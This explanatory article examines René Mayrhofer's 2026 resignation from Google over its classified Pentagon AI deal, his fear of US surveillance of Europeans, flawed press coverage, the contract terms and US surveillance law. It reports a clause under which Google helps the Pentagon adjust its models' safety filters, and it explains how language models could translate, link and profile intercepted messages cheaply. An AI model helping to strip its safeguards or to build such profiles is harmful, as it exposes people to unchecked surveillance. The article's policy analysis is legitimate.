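# René Mayrhofer's warning about Google's Pentagon AI deal and European researchers

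## Who is René Mayrhofer, and what did Google agree with the Pentagon?

René Mayrhofer is a professor of computer security at Johannes Kepler University Linz (JKU) in Austria. He also worked for Google on the security of Android, its operating system for phones, from 2017 until he resigned in May 2026. Three weeks before his resignation, Google had agreed to let the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon) use its AI models for classified work. Mayrhofer told colleagues he thought Google's products were likely to be used against him and people close to him. The Trump administration calls the department the Department of War, and that name appears on its official papers from 2026.

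### A university chair and a job at Google

Mayrhofer earned his master's degree and doctorate at JKU. According to his Google Research profile, *Rene Mayrhofer*, he also held a professorship in mobile computing at the Upper Austria University of Applied Sciences, a guest professorship in Vienna and a research fellowship at Lancaster University in Britain. He heads JKU's Institute of Networks and Security, according to the staff list, *INS Team*. Much of his research concerns digital identity, and since 2020 he has led a laboratory on private ways for people to authenticate themselves in the physical world.

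Mayrhofer had studied Android's security from outside Google since 2009 and found the company's internal team very hard for academics to reach. In 2017, Google offered him the post of Director of Android Platform Security, an offer he called "impossible to refuse" in *Why I’m Forced to Say Farewell*, the resignation post on his website (Mayrhofer, 2026). He moved with his family to Mountain View, California, and took leave from JKU, but kept supervising master's and doctoral students there, according to his USENIX speaker biography, *René Mayrhofer, Google*. The family moved back after nearly two years. In a message preserved in *rene_mobile’s Twitter Archive*, he announced that the university would again be his main job and that he would stay involved with Android security, working on its longer-term strategy.

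From about 2019, Mayrhofer held both a university chair and a job at Google. In a 2026 social media post, reproduced by the site Elektrine, he described the Google job as a "continuing (part-time) engagement". *The Android Platform Security Model (2023)*, by Mayrhofer, Vander Stoep and colleagues (2019), is the standard account of how Android protects its users and lists both employers beside his name.

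Press reports disagreed about Mayrhofer's title when he left. Business Insider's *A Google Director Quit Over the Company’s Pentagon AI Deal* (2026), whose reporter obtained his farewell note, called him "a director for Android platform security", while TechSpot called him a principal software engineer. TechSpot was closer, since Google had already put another engineer, Sudhi Herle, in charge of Android Platform Security by the time Herle was due to speak at a JKU symposium on Android. The programme for a 2024 conference talk by Mayrhofer and Lins refers to his directorship in the past tense, and his Google profile gives him an advisory role. eWeek's *Google Security Leader Resigns, Says Company Has ‘Lost Its Moral Compass’* (2026) says he moved from the directorship to a principal engineering and architecture role. The confusion may come from his own website, where the page for a talk, *The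 Android Platform Security Model (and the security of actual devices)* (2023), still introduced him as "Director of Engineering". In 2026 he was most probably a former director working part-time as a principal engineer, a senior role but outside the top management he blamed for the deal.

Mayrhofer worked on phones at Google. He wrote that he was "never really involved with the cloud side of things", and he knew of no part he had played in AI covered by the deal, so he had no special insight into what the Pentagon would do with Google's models. He did have long experience with a related problem, known to engineers as the insider attack. Many companies contribute code and components to a phone, and an employee of any one of them could compromise it, by mistake or on purpose. In Android Pie, Google introduced a defence for the tamper-resistant chip that checks a user's passcode and guards the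 encryption keys. Unless the user cooperates, neither Google nor the phone's manufacturer can extract the keys by sending the chip altered firmware. Because the hardware blocks this abuse, users of such a phone do not need to rely on Google's good intentions to prevent it.

### From Project Maven to GenAI.mil

Mayrhofer was still new at Google when its staff forced the company out of Project Maven, in which the Pentagon used AI to pick out objects in footage filmed by drones. In 2018 roughly 4,000 employees signed a petition against Google's part in it and at least 12 resigned, according to The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*. Mayrhofer signed the staff letter that year. He later recalled that Google "canceled" Pentagon contracts after the protest, which slightly overstates what happened with Maven. Google let that contract, worth a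 few million dollars, expire in March 2019, and the data-analysis company Palantir took over the work.

The protest also led Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to publish the AI Principles in 2018, a set of company rules listing applications that Google would not pursue. The list included weapons and other technologies whose main purpose is to injure people, surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms", and any technology whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights. The surveillance pledge covered people of every nationality, including Austrians like Mayrhofer, although Google decided which norms counted. When he resigned, Mayrhofer quoted these passages at length to help explain why the company had once suited an academic with his principles.

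In February 2025 Google removed the pledges on weapons and surveillance. Demis Hassabis, who leads the London-based AI laboratory Google DeepMind, co-wrote a company blog post that gave global competition for AI leadership as a reason. Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International condemned the change.

By then Google had been rebuilding its defence business for some years. In December 2022 it won a share of a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $9 billion, alongside Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. In 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with several AI companies, including Google, according to Reuters' *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports* (2026). In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, an AI platform for its personnel that ran on Google's Gemini models. In March 2026 Google added AI agents, which can carry out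 multi-step tasks such as summarising meetings and drafting budgets. GenAI.mil handles only unclassified work. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, told Bloomberg in March that classified and top-secret systems would come next and that talks with Google had begun.

### What classified work means

Classified work is government work done on secret networks. Outsiders, often including the supplier, cannot see what is on them. The Pentagon ranks these networks by "impact level". Level 6 is for secret data, and level 7 is a semi-official name for the most highly classified systems, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). Reuters lists mission planning and weapons targeting among the uses of these networks. Business Insider adds intelligence gathering, the use most directly relevant to Mayrhofer's fear.

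Google's staff worried above all about air-gapped networks, which have no connection to the public internet. The Next Web points out that on such a network, Google cannot see what users ask the model, what it answers, or what anyone decides based on the answer. Google therefore has to trust the customer. Mayrhofer had spent years at Google working on hardware designed to make that kind of trust unnecessary.

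The deal's central term, the lawful-purpose clause, lets the Pentagon use Google's AI for "any lawful government purpose" instead of listing permitted or forbidden uses. The contract also has wording on domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, but Google has no right to veto lawful government decisions.

The Pentagon had pressed the same standard on Google's competitors. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused to drop its contractual bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 the Pentagon responded by declaring the company a supply-chain risk, a designation Anthropic has fought in court. Google was negotiating with the Pentagon soon after that designation. OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI had reached agreements for classified use before the end of February.

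### The deal, day by day

On Monday 27 April 2026 Google employees sent Pichai an open letter. The organisers said it had more than 600 signatures, including those of more than 20 directors, senior directors and vice presidents, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). The Next Web reported lower counts over the same two days, with 580 in its article on the letter and 560 in *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon*. A week later a DeepMind researcher put the total at around a thousand, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*. The Maven petition had drawn about four times as many signatures.

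The signatories asked Pichai "to refuse to make our AI systems available for classified workloads", according to CBS News' *Hundreds of Google workers urge CEO to refuse classified AI work*. Better contract terms would not have met this request. The signatories reasoned that refusal was the only guarantee because the networks were secret, so Google could not learn whether the Pentagon kept to any limits in a contract. One organiser said the harms they had in mind were the profiling of individuals and the targeting of innocent civilians.

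Google signed the same day, at 4 p.m. according to a person familiar with the matter cited in Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). Bloomberg's first story about the letter, *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026), is time-stamped 12:10 p.m. in Washington. The letter had therefore been public for about four hours if the source meant Washington time, or about seven if the source meant California time. This short interval suggests that the terms were settled before the protest became public, though the talks had been known since March.

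The technology publication The Information reported the deal and the lawful-purpose clause on Tuesday 28 April, citing one unnamed person. A Pentagon official confirmed the agreement to Bloomberg, and a Google spokesperson said the company had amended its existing contract with the department. Google also said in a statement, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026), that it was "proud" to be among the companies supporting national security. So the deal certainly exists, but the exact wording of the clause is less certain because it comes from a press report about a contract whose full details are classified, as Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal* noted.

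On Friday 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies. Some reports counted seven because the morning release named only Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Reflection and SpaceX, which by then included xAI. The office of the Pentagon's technology chief added Oracle hours later, and the current version of the War Department's official text, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, lists all eight. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some companies were still working out the details of their contracts that day.

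The official announcement uses the phrase "lawful operational use" where The Information reported "any lawful government purpose". The second phrase is wider on its face, since a government has many purposes besides military operations. Outsiders cannot tell whether the Pentagon was paraphrasing Google's contract or describing a common term for all eight companies. More than two months later, Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, raised the question in a letter of 6 July to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth. Warren (2026) complained that the department had given Congress and the public no details of the contracts beyond the phrase "lawful operational use". She asked for the full text of each contract, an account of any differences between them, and the safeguards on domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Her questions on surveillance covered the data of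 US nationals but not of people abroad.

There was little official discussion of the deal inside Google. The DeepMind researcher who spoke to Nolan said that many colleagues did not know about it, because management had never clearly announced the negotiations or the signing. The closest thing to a reply was an internal memo on responsible AI and military partnerships that did not explicitly acknowledge the agreement. A former employee who had resigned over Maven told Nolan that Google had shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network after that protest, which made it harder for staff to organise. Mayrhofer also complained that top management had made the company's recent decisions, including the military deals, without debate.

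His farewell note is dated 18 May. He later posted it on his website, in a version last updated on 7 June, and confirmed to Business Insider that it was genuine. His notice period ran until 31 August, and he used it to hand over his projects, but he withdrew at once from any work on AI systems that might fall under the deal.

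## What did Mayrhofer write about Europeans, and how was it reported?

Mayrhofer's farewell note is mostly about Google, but in one short passage he predicted that the US government would use Google's AI for mass surveillance of EU citizens. He also had reasons for leaving that were unrelated to Europe, and they would probably have been enough for him to resign. Several journalists who reported the warning made it sound less certain and applied it to more people.

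### The internal note and the public post

Mayrhofer sent the note of 18 May to colleagues under the title "Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass". On his website, he added "Why I'm Forced to Say Farewell" before that title. A news report, *Only choice to resign* (2026), gives 7 June as the day he posted it there, but the page lists that date only as its last update, so he may have posted it earlier. Telecomlive's *Google’s Android security head resigns* reports that he remarked on his site that the note had spread much further than he expected. If he wrote that remark by 7 June, he cannot have meant the press coverage, because Business Insider's report made the note widely known only around 11 June.

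Business Insider quoted Mayrhofer's internal note, while eWeek quoted the public post on his website, which was worded slightly differently. He told colleagues that strictly defensive military action was "somewhat more nuanced" than offensive warfare, but in public he called it "somewhat different". He also blamed "the current Google management" in the note and dropped "current" from the post. These differences don't alter his argument, but they help show which version a journalist used. TechSpot and Collins (2026), in *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass’*, an article for the technology site TechRadar, both included "current" because they drew on Business Insider's report and not on the public post.

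### The argument about Europe

Most of the post describes how Google changed, but Mayrhofer's view of the US government had changed too. Donald Trump was already president when Google offered him the job in 2017. Mayrhofer recalled that he and his family "had qualms" about this, but that Trump "seemed contained, even ineffective". By 2026 he saw the government as a threat to himself. His argument has four steps:

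1. The US government has become hostile to him as a European academic.
2. What this government treats as "any lawful purpose" will include mass surveillance of EU citizens.
3. Google's AI will therefore probably be used "directly against me and mine".
4. He cannot go on working for the company that supplies it.

As evidence of the hostility, Mayrhofer cited a Politico report that Ghent University in Belgium had warned its staff about collaborating with American universities. The report is evidence that other European academics had become wary of the United States, but it does not show that the US government was monitoring any of them or had taken an interest in Mayrhofer.

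Mayrhofer stated firmly that the lawful purposes allowed by Google's contract *will* include mass surveillance of EU citizens. For the phrase "any lawful purpose" he linked to Nolan's 4 May article, published two weeks before he wrote the note. He was a senior Google engineer citing the press for the central term of his own employer's contract, which fits his complaint that management had communicated nothing about the deal. The clause covers what Google allows the government to do, but not what the government will choose to do, so for that part of his prediction he relied on his own judgement of the current administration.

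Even if he is right about that, the Pentagon would not necessarily use Google's AI against him "directly". If the US government monitored EU citizens in bulk, it would collect Mayrhofer's data along with that of about 450 million other people. To expect anything more personal, he needs a reason for it to take an interest in people like him, and the hostility to European academics is meant to be that reason. Without it, any EU citizen could make the same argument. Mayrhofer was more careful here and wrote only that such use was likely.

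In the phrase "me and mine", "mine" most naturally means his family, but it could also include his students and colleagues. He wrote of "Google (AI) products", and the brackets leave it unclear whether he was also worried about Google's other products, which the deal on AI models does not cover.

Mayrhofer already knew from his work on insider attacks that someone might turn a company's technology on its own users. His team's motto was to "make things so secure that we ourselves can't break them", whether the user was a celebrity or a refugee. He listed protections against "a potentially malicious sub-part of Google itself" among the team's achievements. With the Pentagon deal, he thought the danger came from a customer that top management had let in.

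The last step in Mayrhofer's reasoning, from expecting harm to resigning, depends on a view about complicity. He objected to remaining part of a company whose products he expected to harm him and his family. He had not been working on the models, and his leaving would not stop the Pentagon from using them. Nor did he suggest that it would make him or his family any safer. Someone who shared his fear could still stay at Google to protect Android's users, an option he told Business Insider he had weighed.

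### Reasons that do not depend on Europe

Mayrhofer would still have had strong personal grounds for resigning if the argument about Europe failed. He described himself as a pacifist who had decided long ago not to work for militaries engaged in offensive warfare. This objection applies to planning an attack on any country, and it would hold even if the contract protected every European from surveillance. He made an exception for strictly defensive action, but that does not weaken the objection much, because the lawful-purpose clause does not limit the Pentagon to defence.

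Pacifism alone does not fully explain why Mayrhofer left Google, since he was not personally working for the military. He also refused to support the US military even indirectly. But he had stayed while Google took on its cloud and GenAI.mil work for the Pentagon, and for 15 months after it dropped its pledges on weapons and surveillance. A strict refusal of all indirect support would have required him to leave earlier, unless he did not know the details of the Pentagon work.

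Mayrhofer told Business Insider that the decision to leave had been hard only because he was "balancing the good I could still do within Android security" against "tolerating the military angle". This suggests he had put up with some military business for the sake of his work on phones but could not accept the April deal. His pacifism explains why he objected to military work at all, but the secrecy of the new work and the lawful-purpose clause better explain why he left in May 2026.

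Mayrhofer also objected that what the current US government calls lawful had "already been repeatedly demonstrated" to violate international law. He did not name a particular violation in that sentence. The objection applies whoever the victims are, but it lends some support to his argument about Europe. If a government considers acts lawful even when international law forbids them, a promise to use AI lawfully gives people outside the United States little reassurance.

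Mayrhofer's two remaining complaints were about Google itself. He accused management of having "quietly abandoned" its goal of becoming carbon-neutral because AI models use so much energy. He introduced the military deals with the word "Worse", ranking them above the climate goal, and did not claim that the climate goal alone would have made him leave. He complained that decisions were taken without debate, and compared this with the company he had joined, where the founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, still answered tough questions every week. That complaint would hold even if the Pentagon deal turned out to be harmless.

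Even if Mayrhofer's claims about hostility and surveillance were wrong, his pacifism would therefore still have given him a reason to leave Google, but his warning to Europeans would be unfounded.

In the social media post announcing his departure, Mayrhofer wrote that the deal was "completely misaligned with my personal ethical principles" and did not mention Europeans or surveillance. But in the farewell note, the sentence about "me and mine" comes directly before his statement that he saw no alternative to resigning. The argument about Europe was clearly important to him, but he could explain his decision without it.

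### What he did not claim

Mayrhofer wrote about his own position and did not describe the risks to European researchers in general. He did not say which of them the Pentagon might monitor, what data it might use or what might happen to them as a result. He also did not report that the deal had damaged any research partnership.

The one practical loss he mentioned, in the social media post, was that after leaving Google he could no longer act as a contact point to teams there. This may matter to other academics, since he had found those teams very hard to reach before he joined. He added that he would continue his research at the university on digital identity, secure communication and operating systems, and that Android would remain one of his interests. He invited people to contact him about working together.

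Mayrhofer also did not call on colleagues to follow him. He told Business Insider that there were "very good people left" on his team and that he did not blame them for staying. He acknowledged that he could afford to leave because he did not depend on his income from Google, and that many others were not in that situation. "As a tenured academic in the EU, I am quite privileged," he said. According to the headline of the Telecomlive report, he called the decision easy. The two accounts are compatible if he found the principle clear and regretted only the work he was giving up.

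Mayrhofer was proud that Android 10 had made full-device encryption the default even on the cheapest phones, and that Google had introduced encrypted backups that it cannot read itself. By resigning, he gave up his chance to push for more such protections from inside the company.

The tenure he mentioned made leaving easier for him than it would have been for a colleague with a mortgage and no second employer, so his resignation is weaker evidence of how strongly he felt than theirs would have been. The silence of others is also weak evidence against him, because some of them may have shared his fears but been unable to act on them.

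### How the press retold it

The story spread across Europe within about a week of Business Insider's report. In Sweden on 13 June, Stenlund's *Google-chef lämnar i protest* (2026) presented the resignation as the latest internal protest against Google's changed attitude to military AI. The photo caption put Mayrhofer's academic career in the past tense, although the university had been his main employer for years. On 17 June, in the Polish commentary *Historyczna zmiana. Google traci kluczowego pracownika, a ten krytykuje firmę*, Mielnik (2026) emphasised his academic work, writing that the scientist from Linz had won recognition for fighting the mass tracking of citizens, and called his departure a blow to Google's image. A day later, the Danish headline of Computerworld's *Magtfuld Google-direktør smækker med døren* (2026) described him as a "powerful" Google director who was slamming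 the door and raging. Mayrhofer himself wrote more mildly that he was "quite sad" and told his colleagues that he would miss them.

Some English-language reports left out Europe. Collins covered the carbon goals, international law and the 2018 AI Principles, and added that Google had agreed to the deal to avoid Anthropic's fate, but did not mention surveillance of EU citizens. eWeek also left this out, although its reporter quoted from the public post that discusses it. Readers of either article would have taken Mayrhofer for a pacifist unhappy with management, and would not have known that he felt personally threatened.

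Other outlets kept the passage but weakened it. Mayrhofer wrote that the lawful purposes will include mass surveillance of EU citizens, but Business Insider reported his concern that they "could include" it. TechSpot likewise reported a fear that some of Google's AI products "could be used for mass surveillance". The difference matters because almost any capable AI model could be used to monitor people. Mayrhofer predicted that one government would do so, which is a much bolder claim that later events could prove wrong.

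Business Insider also changed who the hostility was aimed at, reporting that Mayrhofer believed the US government had become hostile to "educational institutions". He was writing about himself as a European academic. Business Insider's wording could equally describe a dispute between Washington and American universities, and without the European detail it is hard to see why he expected the government to use Google's AI against him in particular.

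News coverage extended Mayrhofer's claim to more people as well as weakening it. The French site Les Numériques reported on 12 June that he believed the tools would probably be used against European citizens, keeping his "likely" but broadening "me and mine". It quoted the original sentence correctly further down, and the distortion is fairly small, since he did expect surveillance of EU citizens in general. The news site NewsBytes went further and wrote that the deal put European researchers in a "tough spot", which suggests an awkward professional dilemma, perhaps over whether to work with American partners. Mayrhofer had described no such dilemma for researchers as a group. He feared that the US government would use his employer's technology against him and people close to him, a narrower and more serious concern.

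Several articles contain plain errors. Mayrhofer had written, as a statement of principle, that he could not be involved with "proactively harming people." TechSpot changed the verb inside the quotation marks and made the sentence refer to Google's "willingness" to harm people, which turned his principle into an accusation. TechSpot also reported that he argued the good people left at Google were losing influence, but in the remarks Business Insider published, he said only that he could not align himself with the company's direction. The headline of *Only choice to resign* credits him with saying that the Pentagon deal abandons Pichai's principles. But he quoted the 2018 pledges to describe the company he had joined, and Google had withdrawn those on weapons and surveillance well before the deal.

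Les Numériques misapplied Mayrhofer's complaint about the lack of internal debate to that withdrawal, when he had been writing about the climate goals and the military deals. It also said he had cited a warning from KU Leuven, but the report he had linked was about Ghent University. Business Insider had mentioned only "a Belgian university", and the French writer may have guessed the name from that.

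## Could Google's AI be used to monitor people in Europe under the deal?

The reported terms of the Pentagon deal allow the US government to use Google's AI on the communications of people in Europe if US law allows it to collect and study them. US law often allows this because it protects a non-US person (broadly, someone who is neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident) much less than an American, although agencies still need an intelligence purpose. Press accounts of the deal describe the permitted uses of Google's models but do not report how the Pentagon has used them.

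### The wording of the contract

The most detailed account of the contract comes from The Information, whose report Reuters summarised on 28 April. Besides the lawful-purpose clause, three reported terms matter for surveillance:

- Both sides agree that Google's AI "is not intended for, and should not be used for, domestic mass surveillance", nor for autonomous weapons, "without appropriate human oversight and control".
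- Google must help to adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks.
- Google gets no right to "control or veto lawful Government operational decision-making".

Reuters said in an early version of its story that it could not verify the report. But a Google spokesperson later gave the agency a statement with almost the same wording about surveillance and weapons, so at least that sentence is probably accurate. The phrase about human oversight comes at the end of the sentence and could apply to surveillance as well as to weapons. If it does, the sentence would allow even mass surveillance inside the United States, as long as a person supervised it.

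AI companies train their models to refuse some requests and run separate software that blocks others. A commercial model might refuse to compile a file on a private individual, for example. Under the reported term on filters, Google would have to help the Pentagon remove such restrictions.

Critics focused on the word "should". Transformer's *Google’s Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers* quotes Charlie Bullock, a senior researcher at the Institute for Law and AI, as saying that "should not" differs from "shall not" or "will not". Lawyers normally write "shall not" to impose a duty and "should not" to make a recommendation. The words "not intended for" describe the parties' intent but forbid nothing. If the Pentagon used the system for domestic mass surveillance anyway, Google would struggle to identify a promise the Pentagon had broken. Alex Turner, a DeepMind research scientist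 who later left over the deal, called the wording "aspirational language with no legal restrictions", according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal*.

The criticism is sound, but the contract does contain one firm limit. Google agreed only to "lawful" uses, which excludes any that break US law. However, government lawyers would make the initial decision about what is lawful, and Google could neither overrule them nor see what happened on an air-gapped network. The choice between "should" and "shall" is therefore important for people in the United States. A stronger verb would not help Mayrhofer, who lives in Austria, because the sentence covers only domestic surveillance.

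### OpenAI's terms and Anthropic's demands

Google's competitors negotiated harder over surveillance, but they too were trying to protect Americans. OpenAI published part of its contract in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The Pentagon may use OpenAI's system for "all lawful purposes", but the system "shall not be intentionally used" for domestic surveillance of US persons and nationals, including tracking them with personal data bought from commercial sellers. These terms are firmer than Google's, but they don't restrict surveillance of foreigners abroad. Intelligence work must comply with existing US law and have a "defined foreign intelligence purpose", a condition that monitoring a European could meet.

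Google's and OpenAI's wording would treat some Europeans differently. For example, Google's word "domestic" plausibly covers an Austrian researcher in Boston on a temporary visa because she is inside the United States, but OpenAI's clause probably does not because she is not a US person. Neither clause covers her once she returns to Austria.

Anthropic gave up its good standing as a Pentagon supplier to defend a ban on mass *domestic* surveillance. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's CEO explained why the company refused to drop the ban, and added: "We support the use of AI for lawful foreign intelligence and counterintelligence missions" (Amodei, 2026). Even if Google had won the same terms Anthropic demanded, Mayrhofer could have made the same argument about Europe.

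| | Google, as reported | OpenAI, as published | Anthropic, as demanded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic surveillance | "Should not" be used for mass surveillance | "Shall not be intentionally used" on US persons and nationals | No mass surveillance |
| Safety filters | Google helps to adjust them on request | OpenAI keeps control | Anthropic keeps its safeguards on surveillance and autonomous weapons |
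| National Security Agency | Not mentioned in the reported terms | Would need a new agreement | No exclusion demanded |
| Surveillance of people in Europe | No separate limit in the reported terms | Existing US law only | Existing US law only |

One of OpenAI's terms could help Europeans, although the company sought it to reassure Americans. OpenAI announced that the Pentagon had "affirmed" that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use the company's services without a new agreement. The NSA is the main US agency for intercepting foreign communications, so keeping a model away from it would protect Europeans more than any wording about domestic surveillance.

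It is unclear how firm that exclusion is. The two new clauses OpenAI published do not mention the NSA, and the exclusion appears only in OpenAI's account of what the Pentagon told it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 3 March that the parties had agreed on the added surveillance language but had not formally signed it. The Intercept (2026) wrote that OpenAI's "muddled messaging" that week raised further doubts about what the company would do for the government.

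### Does the deal cover the NSA?

The NSA is part of the Department of Defense, as are the Defense Intelligence Agency, which analyses foreign militaries, and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which studies satellite images and maps. A contract with the department could therefore cover the agencies most likely to handle Europeans' messages. In the published accounts, neither Google nor the Pentagon has disclosed enough detail to tell whether Google's contract does. Reuters and Axios name the department as the customer and report no exclusion like OpenAI's.

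Whether the deal covers the NSA matters because of Section 702, the law that lets the government obtain foreigners' communications from US companies without individual warrants. Only the NSA, the FBI, the CIA and the National Counterterrorism Center receive unprocessed data collected under this law, according to the *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies. Of the four, only the NSA is part of the Department of Defense. If the deal leaves out the NSA, Pentagon staff could still run Google's models on finished intelligence reports that other agencies share with them, but not on the raw Section 702 messages.

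Military and intelligence agencies also increasingly buy large datasets from commercial brokers, according to Tech Policy Press. An agency can buy phone location records without the NSA's interception powers, and Google's models could help it search those records.

### Section 702 and people abroad

Section 702 is the part of US surveillance law most relevant to anyone in Europe with an account at an American company. Each year, the attorney general and the director of national intelligence write a certification that sets out the kinds of intelligence they want and the rules for collecting it. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which works largely in secret, reviews the certification but does not approve each target. NSA analysts choose the targets and enter a "selector", such as an e-mail address or a telephone number, and the company that runs the service must hand over the communications.

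An analyst must reasonably believe that the person using the selector is a non-US person outside the United States, and must explain in writing why they expect that person to possess, receive or communicate foreign intelligence information. The Justice Department reviews the NSA's decisions afterwards. The court has approved certifications on foreign governments and related entities, terrorism, weapons of mass destruction and, since April 2025, the drug trade.

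The target does not have to be a spy or a suspect. An academic who discusses digital identity with officials at a European ministry might conceivably have information about a foreign government that an analyst considers useful. Messages to students about their theses would not normally meet the test. Dislike of European academics would not meet it either, but an official could disguise a hostile motive as an intelligence need, and the target would have little chance of finding out.

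Mayrhofer predicted *mass* surveillance, while ODNI says that Section 702 "does not permit bulk collection". The number of targets is still large. ODNI estimates that agencies had 349,823 worldwide in 2025, up from 291,824 in 2024 and 268,590 in 2023, but it does not break the total down by region. The share of European Union residents targeted must be far below one in 1,300, which is roughly what it would be if every target lived there, because the targets also include people in the rest of the world, as well as groups and organisations. Many more people have messages in the databases because they wrote to a target.

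Agencies don't need a judge's approval to search the data they have collected for a European, but every search, whatever the person's nationality, must be reasonably likely to retrieve foreign intelligence information. The law also let agencies search the data to vet foreigners who wanted to travel to the United States, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress. A European academic might therefore come up in a search just because of a planned trip to an American conference.

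Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026, less than a month after Mayrhofer sent his farewell note, but the government still collects communications under it. The surveillance court reportedly approved a one-year certification in March, and the law keeps existing orders in force until they expire. American companies must still comply, and the court can hold them in contempt if they refuse. Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, gives 17 March 2027 as the last day of this arrangement.

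In late November, Congress was still arguing about what should follow. Senior Democrats on the intelligence committees wanted to renew the law before the newly elected Congress took office, while Senator Ron Wyden, a longstanding critic of the programme, opposed renewal without major reforms. The main reform under discussion would require a warrant for searches about Americans. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), an article on the community news site anoni.net, infers that even then agencies could still search for Europeans without one.

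Europeans would gain much more if Congress let the law expire. After March, the government would generally need an individual court order to obtain a target's communications from an American company. It would have to show probable cause that the target was a foreign power or the agent of one, and very few professors would meet that definition. In June, two Republican committee chairmen, Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, urged the administration to prepare for a lapse by looking for other ways to collect the same intelligence and, if necessary, drafting an executive order to fill the gap.

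### Presidential orders and European safeguards

Executive Order 12333, rather than Section 702, governs much US surveillance abroad. President Reagan issued the order in 1981, and it sets the general rules for American intelligence agencies. It covers interception abroad that Congress has left outside the surveillance statute, and no court approves individual targets who are foreigners. Agencies also rely on the order when they buy commercial datasets, according to Tech Policy Press. OpenAI's contract lists it among the laws its customer must follow, so the company evidently expected that intelligence work under the order might involve its models.

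President Biden added protections for foreigners in October 2022 with Executive Order 14086. Under the order, agencies may collect signals intelligence, which includes intercepted messages, only for a list of security objectives, and the collection must be necessary for and proportionate to those objectives. They may not collect it to suppress criticism or dissent, so the order forbids spying on a European academic merely because of his opinions.

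The same order requires agencies to prioritize targeted collection, but lets them gather communications in bulk for a shorter list of purposes, including counterterrorism and cybersecurity, when targeted methods would not be enough. This is the clearest legal support for Mayrhofer's word "mass". A president can also add new objectives and keep them secret for security reasons, or revoke the order without asking Congress. In its April 2026 report, ODNI still listed the order among the rules that agencies must follow.

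An Austrian who suspects a violation can complain through the national data protection authority. An ODNI official investigates, and a special body called the Data Protection Review Court can then review the result and order a remedy. The complainant never learns whether an agency collected their messages, so Mayrhofer could not use the procedure to find out whether his prediction had come true.

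The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which is supposed to check these safeguards from outside, has been weak. President Trump removed its three Democratic members in January 2025, which left it without a quorum. In a review published in September 2025, the board found that agencies had successfully updated their policies to comply with Biden's order. The review is useful evidence about the written rules, but it examined policies, guidance and training, which do not prove that analysts follow those rules.

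The EU-US Data Privacy Framework, which depends on these American promises, has let European organisations send personal data to American companies that agree to its rules since July 2023. The European Commission approved it after concluding that Biden's order gave Europeans adequate protection. The EU's Court of Justice had annulled two earlier arrangements, in 2015 and 2020, largely because of US surveillance.

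Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, also challenged the new framework. The EU's General Court dismissed his case in September 2025, and he appealed to the Court of Justice the next month. If he wins, companies such as Google will lose an important legal basis for receiving data from Europe. The ruling would not stop the NSA from intercepting messages or the Pentagon from analysing data it already holds, because European courts have no power over either.

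### What a language model adds after collection

The Pentagon deal does not give the government access to anyone's Gmail account. Google had to answer Section 702 orders before it signed the deal, and would still have to if it cancelled. The AI matters later, when an agency has more text than its staff can read.

A research group in Linz might write messages that mix German, English, technical jargon and first names. A conventional search finds messages containing a particular address or keyword. A language model can also translate the messages for an analyst who knows no German, summarize long exchanges, and sort messages by meaning. If the analyst asked for discussions of weaknesses in a government identity system, the model could find a relevant message that contained none of those words.

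Linking separate pieces of data about a person comes closest to what Mayrhofer fears. For example, one message might mention "René", another might give a telephone number, and a third might describe a trip to a conference. A model can identify all three as possibly concerning the same man and combine them into a profile. Amodei, arguing for limits on the surveillance of Americans, warned that powerful AI could assemble scattered, harmless-looking data into "a comprehensive picture of any person's life", automatically and on a huge scale. The same technique works equally well on data about people in Austria.

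Intelligence agencies had machine translation and automatic sorting long before the current models, so Google's AI would extend an old capability. The AI would also make mistakes. ODNI gives the example of an analyst who must tell an innocent traveller from a terrorist with a similar name and similar travel patterns. A model that misjudged only 1% of a million messages would make 10,000 errors. Some of those errors might attribute one person's words to someone else, who could be harmed more by the resulting false profile than by an accurate one.

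Encryption limits such monitoring. Google cannot hand over the readable content of an end-to-end encrypted message or backup if it does not hold the keys, though it may still have account details and connection records. Mayrhofer's work on Android therefore offers some protection against the use he feared, since an agency would have to decrypt text before a model could summarise it.

### The cost of reading a million messages

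A rough calculation shows how cheap such analysis could be. AI companies charge by the token, a fragment of text that is often shorter than a word. The calculation assumes round prices of $1 for every million tokens a model reads and $5 for every million it writes. These prices are illustrative, not an estimate of what the Pentagon pays Google.

A million messages of 500 tokens each contain 500 million tokens, which the model could read for $500. If it also wrote a 50-token summary of each message, the 50 million tokens of output would cost another $250. The total would be $750, or $7,500 at ten times the assumed prices. A person who spent one minute on each message would need about 16,700 hours, or more than eight years of full-time work.

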